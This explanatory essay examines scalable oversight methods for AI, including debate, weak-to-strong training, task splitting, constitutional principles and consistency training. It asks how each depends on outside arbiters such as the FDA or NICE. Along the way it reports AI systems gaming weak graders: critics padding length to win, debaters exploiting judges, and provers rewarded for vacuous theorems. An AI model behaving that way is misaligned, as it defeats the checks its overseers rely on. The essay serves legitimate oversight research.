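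That result is encouraging, but the ratings measure how helpful a note seems. An AI writer trained on them could learn to sound fair and well sourced without becoming more accurate, much as models learn to exploit a weak grader. Li and other researchers, including some at X, acknowledged this risk when they proposed the arrangement in 2025, and they also worried that too many AI drafts could overwhelm the volunteer raters and discourage human writers. The system's standing used to rest on ordinary users both writing and judging the notes. Now users might only judge them, and a developer who uses notes as training labels could be copying the output of another company's model.

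The owner, Elon Musk, still controls Community Notes. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the popularity of Ukraine's president, he said governments and the traditional media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. Open code lets outsiders notice such a change, but it doesn't let them stop it.

### Whose regulator counts

Even an undisputed official authority has standing only in some places. The FDA's power to approve drugs, for example, doesn't extend to Britain or Brazil. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited which authorities models cite when people ask about mental health, in *Curbside Chatbots*. They gave 41 models descriptions of 19 situations, such as depression or a recent bereavement, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Each description came with questions about what the model would recommend.

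The researchers searched the models' answers for medicines regulators from six jurisdictions. The models cited the FDA in 19.9% of 35,055 answers, while national regulators other than the FDA appeared in fewer than 0.1%. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, appeared in about 3%. The models cited the FDA more often in answers about medication (30%) and procedures such as brain stimulation (45%).

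Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine with FDA approval for binge-eating disorder, and all 41 models mentioned it. When asked about medication, they recommended it in 79% of answers to patients and 91% of answers to clinicians, and never advised against it. In Britain the drug is licensed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder but not for binge eating, and NICE advises against offering medication as the only treatment. It would be true to tell a British patient that the drug is FDA-approved, but she still wouldn't know what her own doctor is likely to prescribe.

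The audit may overstate the problem. Flathers and colleagues used American accounts and American English, and their questions named no country, so the models had some reason to assume an American user. They also tested the models without the instructions, memory and web search that a finished chatbot may have. The study can't show whether a model would switch regulators if it knew where the user lived, and it covers only mental health.

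When answering questions about therapy, the models rarely cited a regulator or guideline body. They called an option "evidence-based" in 47% of answers and the "gold standard" in 26%. A patient can look up what the FDA or NICE has decided and complain if it seems wrong, but she can't do that with a phrase like "gold standard" because it doesn't identify who made the judgment.

A developer can find out how a chatbot chooses between regulators by repeating the audit with the user's country stated, then with only indirect clues such as British spelling, and then in other languages. Where official bodies disagree and the user's country is unclear, the chatbot can ask, or say which country its answer applies to. Some users will want a foreign regulator's answer, for instance because their own regulator hasn't yet reviewed a drug. The chatbot can give it, provided it names the regulator and says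 that a local doctor may be working under different rules.

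## Whether scalable oversight methods inherit the same weaknesses

A chatbot can name the right regulator only if some regulator has examined the question. Outside bodies will be unable to follow much of the work that developers expect from future AI systems, so no regulator will have examined it. Researchers designed scalable oversight methods for such work. Four well-known methods are debate, weak-to-strong training, breaking a task into parts, and training on written principles. None requires a developer to name an arbiter, but each relies at some point on a judgment, label or text from outside the AI system it supervises.

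Scalable oversight methods can depend on an outside source of truth in two ways. Some use one while they run, as when a debater quotes a medical journal to win a point. Researchers also need one to show that a method works, because they have to compare its results with answers they already trust. This may be true even of methods that don't use an outside source while they run.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so honesty becomes the best strategy even if the judge couldn't have answered the question alone. The debaters choose what to argue and may defend the same answer. A debater can beat a long argument by finding one flaw in it, and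 the judge then has to assess only that point.

A debate relies on outside authority both in the judge's decision and in the texts that debaters may quote. Suppose the debaters argue about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and one cites the large Danish study that found no link. The judge can't repeat the study, so she has to either decide whether to believe the journal that published it or follow the developer's list of acceptable sources. Either way, she relies on an outside authority for the step that settles the debate.

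This dependence was easy to miss in early experiments because they used a text that was right by definition. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only what they quoted from it. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of *consultancies*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Most wrong decisions in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by picking weak quotes.

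A story is a far better arbiter than any agency because it can't be wrong about its own plot. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate in 2024, but without a hidden text, and it did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that part of the earlier gain may have come from debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge.

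### A debate about COVID-19 and its answer key

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which people hold strong views. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges were Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the pandemic. Each judge rated a claim true or false, questioned GPT-4o over three rounds, and then rated the claim again. GPT-4o acted either as two debaters or as one consultant who argued for a random side. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

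| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. However, the comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look more effective than it is. The debate judges were 51 of the 68 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, and the researchers had picked them partly for thoughtful engagement. They started only slightly more accurate, but they had practised and may have read more carefully.

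The correct answers came from an existing dataset, in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. The scores therefore measure how often judges ended up agreeing with published research as those experts interpreted it. That is a sensible standard for claims about masks and viruses, but it still relies on an outside authority.

The same answer key also shaped the debates. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters a pool of web sources, in which factual sources supported the true version of each claim and misinformation supported the false one. The researchers found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable sites for misinformation, so the debater with the correct answer tended to have better material. That is often true in real disputes too, but while a dispute is unresolved, nobody could sort the sources this way without already knowing the answer.

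The researchers also left out claims whose truth depends on the date. This made the test fairer, but it also excluded cases where an authority lags behind the evidence. If someone had run the same experiment in April 2020, using the WHO's positions as the correct answers, and good debating had persuaded judges that COVID was airborne, that would have counted as a failure of debate.

GPT-4o also served as a judge. When the researchers gave it the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, it scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. GPT-4o may have gained some of that lead by training on much of the literature behind the answer key.

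### What debate experiments found in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged. When the researchers combined the votes of groups of judges and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

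Debate affected AI judges very differently, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowering that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges on panels also tended to conform to the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so mixing models made discussion helpful instead of slightly harmful.

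Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps an AI judge. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. Debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it would be useful to test for these two conditions before relying on debate, which requires questions with known answers.

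*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, separates the two kinds of dependence most clearly. The researchers trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge that supplied the reward. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

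| What supplied the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weak judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for the weak judge alone and 77.3 for the reference answers, so it recovered about 45% of the gap. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in training against other weak graders, but with the critic it stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

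But Kenton and colleagues could establish this only because they had reference answers. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers had to impose a limit of up to 150 words, which prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. On subjects without reference answers, a developer would have to hope that restrictions that worked for mathematics still work.

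Rhetoric can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Combining people and AI as raters

A developer can also help human judges without staging a debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They built an AI rater that searches the web, rates each sentence up to 50 times, and takes the majority rating. Its confidence is the share of ratings that agree with the majority.

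The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotes, but not its conclusions, accuracy reached 91.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers picked the 62% threshold on the same data.

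People who saw the AI's reasoning and rating tended to follow them even when the AI was wrong. A one-round debate, in which the AI argued for both ratings, avoided this problem but didn't raise accuracy, perhaps because the text was so long that people ignored it. Once raters had improved with practice, even the quotes stopped helping them.

Jain and colleagues used answers from high-quality human raters as their answer key. If such a key is wrong on 5% of claims, a perfect overseer scores 95%, while one that repeats all the key's mistakes scores 100%. The score therefore becomes less informative as a method approaches the quality of its answer key. The researchers expect good keys to become harder to collect as AI improves, and they suggest that some fields, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a reliable way to make one.

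A later study found the approach hard to extend. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered 3,957 items on subjects from deception to unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Always choosing the right one to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60, so people remained the more independent check. But the automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's did no better on average than using whichever source was more accurate.

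### Weak-to-strong training

OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiments followed four steps:

1. Train a small model on examples with correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
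4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how good the student could have been.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, or 60% of the gap. Students outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, a GPT-4-class student with a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Gains were much smaller when the researchers trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has a lot of knowledge, and the labels serve mostly to identify the task.

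While the method runs, its outside information about what is true comes from the supervisor's labels. The experiments also needed correct answers for the first and last steps. A developer might use a classifier trained on the verdicts of a fact-checker, such as PolitiFact, as the supervisor. The student could disregard scattered mistakes in the supervisor's labels because they follow no pattern. But PolitiFact's rule that speakers must prove their claims produces consistent mistakes, and a capable student could learn to predict PolitiFact's verdicts instead of the truth.

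Based on 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves. This finding favours supervisors with knowledge the student lacks, such as a regulator with unpublished trial data, over an encyclopedia the student has already read.

### Breaking a task into parts

Another approach splits a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer each piece, then combines the answers. It relies on an outside source of truth for the answers to the smallest questions.

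Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, combine splitting with debate. In their example, an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. They suppose that a reader would accept this if most of the correct, published papers in the field supported it. Alice says two thirds of them do. A second AI system, Bob, looks for a lie:

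1. If Alice's overall claim is false, at most half the papers really support it.
2. She must therefore have misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers.
3. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds. His chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.
4. Alice splits her claim about that paper into smaller claims, and they repeat the process. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

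With three rounds and a one-in-four chance in each, Bob finds a false piece in one attempt out of 64. If he repeats the process 293 times, he has a 99% chance of finding one. With 99 papers or claims at every split, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

Bob saves no work if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, because a single mistake could overturn the majority and he would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. It is reasonable to require arguments that can survive some mistakes when people have to judge the pieces, since they will get some wrong.

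Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Their proof represents human judgment as an "oracle" that returns an answer whenever the protocol queries it, and the proof takes those answers as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presents an earlier method of this kind, does the same. These theorems establish that debate can extend a person's judgment to questions too large for that person, but not that the judgment is right. In the example, the published literature is the arbiter, so if most papers in the field rely on the same faulty method and the judge accepts them, Alice can argue honestly and still win with a false claim.

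*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how little of a debate transcript a judge must inspect, and concludes that a few judgments can suffice even for complex tasks. This would save a lot of expensive human time, but it would also give each judgment more weight, including any that relies on an outdated guideline.

In practice, an AI system may answer the small questions itself. Shi and colleagues tested a Gemini model that split tasks into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Across all the tasks, on the questions that Gemini got wrong, groups of raters were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% of the time with this kind of help. The researchers caution that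 the comparison doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that splitting a task can make the person who checks it less independent.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic published the best-known version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices supply the reward. This replaces many thousands of human ratings with a short document.

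Principles rarely specify which claims are true. Under a principle such as "choose the more truthful answer", the model still has to judge which answer is more truthful, using what it learnt in training. If it learnt something false about a drug, it will reward the false answer even while following the principle. A principle such as "follow the national health agency on vaccines" would name an authority to defer to. Under Anthropic's current constitution, by contrast, Claude is meant to follow the evidence even when it contradicts an official body.

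Somebody also has to write the principles, as Jain and colleagues note in arguing that people will stay involved even if AI does all the rating. Anthropic's researchers chose the first set themselves. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. Although voting is a good way to decide how a chatbot should treat people, it is a poor way to settle factual questions such as whether a vaccine is safe.

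### Which weaknesses carry over

| Method | Shared errors | Lag | Capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Shrink if a debater challenges the belief and the judge can check | Shrinks if debaters can cite new studies | Moves to the source list and the judge's instructions | Improves if the transcript is public |
| Weak-to-strong training | Carry over if the supervisor's mistakes are consistent | Carries over in old labels | Carries over and is hard to see | Carries over |
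| Breaking tasks into parts | Carry over in the smallest answers | Shrinks if people update the affected parts | Extends to whoever splits the question | Improves if people can trace each answer |
| Written principles | Carry over, because the model supplies the facts | Carries over in what the model has learnt | Moves to the authors | Depends on who wrote them |

Debate has the best chance of countering lag and capture. A debater could have cited the 2019 trial of Makena more than three years before the FDA withdrew its approval. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, a debater could have quoted the Danish study and other countries' agencies. But this works only if the judge may give a study more weight than an official statement. If a developer tells judges to treat the national agency's position as final, debate will just reproduce that position.

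Shared errors are harder to remove. Two copies of one model have learnt the same things, so neither will dispute a false claim that both accept unless the rules require one of them to. The judge may well accept the claim too, and then all three will agree on something false.

Debate also has weaknesses that a fact-checker's database of verdicts doesn't. Training pushes debaters to adapt their style to please a particular judge. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and the rule against fragile arguments is one response to it. Unequal debaters are another risk. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compares debate with litigation and notes that the prosecution's greater resources distort the outcomes of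 American criminal cases.

### Training for consistency

Some researchers have tried to do without outside labels altogether by relying on logic. A claim and its opposite can't both be true, so a system that knows the truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used this to look for a "truth" pattern in a model's activations. Their method adjusts a probe to minimise

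penalty = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

where p is the probability the probe gives to a claim and q the probability it gives to the opposite claim. The first term punishes contradiction, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. The table applies the formula to the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

| "It causes autism" | "It does not cause autism" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
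| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |

The formula catches the contradiction in the last row, but it gives the truth and its exact reverse the same score, so somebody has to say which is which. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found a deeper problem: many patterns besides truth satisfy the formula. When they added one of two random words to the end of each example, the method could end up detecting which word was added.

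Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) got better results by having a model search for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and are easy to predict from each other, then training on them. On several tests, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The method works only for ideas the model already grasps well, because the labels come from the model itself. Part of the evidence that it finds the truth also depends on an outside authority, because one of the tests was TruthfulQA, whose answer key draws mainly on Wikipedia.

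Consistency makes some lies harder to sustain, since a false claim about a vaccine may clash with facts about autism rates, medical records and the vaccine's history. But a system can also adjust its beliefs about those subjects to fit the claim, much as conspiracy theorists explain away objections. Training for consistency also weakens the contradiction test that Gorbett and colleagues devised, because a checker trained this way seldom contradicts itself.

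### "Scientist AI"

In February 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI would treat a text as evidence and try to explain why somebody wrote it, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the text. If an agency said that vaccines may cause autism, Scientist AI would treat the statement as a fact about the agency, which either new research or an order from a politician could explain.

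Suppose ten websites make the same claim, and any one site would make it with a probability of 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false. One site's claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. If all ten sites wrote independently, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine copied the first, the multiplier is still 3. A system that began by giving independence and copying a 50% chance each would arrive at a multiplier of 3.03, because ten identical claims are themselves a sign of copying. The attraction of such a system is that a propaganda network would find it hard to fool by publishing in bulk.

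No arbiter's word would be final in this scheme, and the system could discount an arbiter it had reason to think was captured. But its answer would depend on its starting assumptions. If it started out thinking that copying was extremely unlikely, the same ten websites could convince it. Some errors would also be undetectable from the data. If everybody believes a false claim for the same reason, they write much the same texts as they would if it were true. The system could then at best report that it is unsure.

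Testing that uncertainty brings back the second kind of dependence. To check whether the system's 90% predictions come true nine times out of ten, someone needs reliable information about what happened. Weather and election results are easy to obtain, but it is much harder to establish whether a drug caused a rare side effect, and people would probably turn to a regulator for the answer.

### Machine-checked proof

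Proof checkers come closest to being an arbiter without the usual weaknesses. In a language such as Lean, the author writes each step of a proof in a form that software can verify, and a small core program accepts or rejects it. The checker isn't trained on web text, so it doesn't have a model's misconceptions. A correct proof doesn't go out of date, and anyone who suspects tampering can rerun the check on their own computer.

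A proof checker can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something its author didn't intend. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is also easy to prove, but it is worthless. An AI system rewarded for producing proofs has an incentive to find such statements.

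A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but these may fill a page when the proof fills thousands. This is perhaps the largest reduction in what people have to judge that any of these methods offers.

Formal proof covers only some questions. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says, as long as the hardware behaves as described. The proof can't establish that the specification is what users need. No one can state "this vaccine is safe" as a theorem about the world, either. Software could verify the calculations in the Danish study, but not that doctors diagnosed the children correctly.

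### Whether beating deference is enough

Supporters of these methods can reply that these criticisms set too high a standard. No source of truth is perfect, and a developer has to use something. A method only has to do better than accepting an arbiter's verdict without question, even if it still uses that arbiter.

This reply is strong where no verdict exists. The alternative there is a person or a weak model judging alone, and debate improved people's judgments in both the COVID-19 study and the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. A doctor who depends on a textbook but also examines the patient is still better than the textbook alone.

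Where a verdict exists, the experiments can't support the reply. None of them compared debate with copying the arbiter, and most couldn't have. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, someone who looked up the experts' label for each claim would have scored 100%, because the study used those labels as the correct answers. An experiment can show that a method beats an arbiter only if it includes cases where the researchers know the arbiter was wrong.

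Researchers could test these methods on past reversals. They could run debates on whether COVID was airborne using only evidence from before WHO changed its position, or on the drug Makena using only what doctors knew in 2020. They would also need disputes in which the arbiter was right not to change its verdict, because otherwise a method that rejected every verdict could score well. The debaters and AI judges should be models whose training ended before the dispute was resolved, since later models would have been trained on the outcome. That rules out most famous cases for current models, so researchers would have to collect open disputes now, save the debates, and wait for the disputes to be resolved. The eventual answer will often come from an arbiter too, but it will rest on evidence that the earlier verdict lacked.
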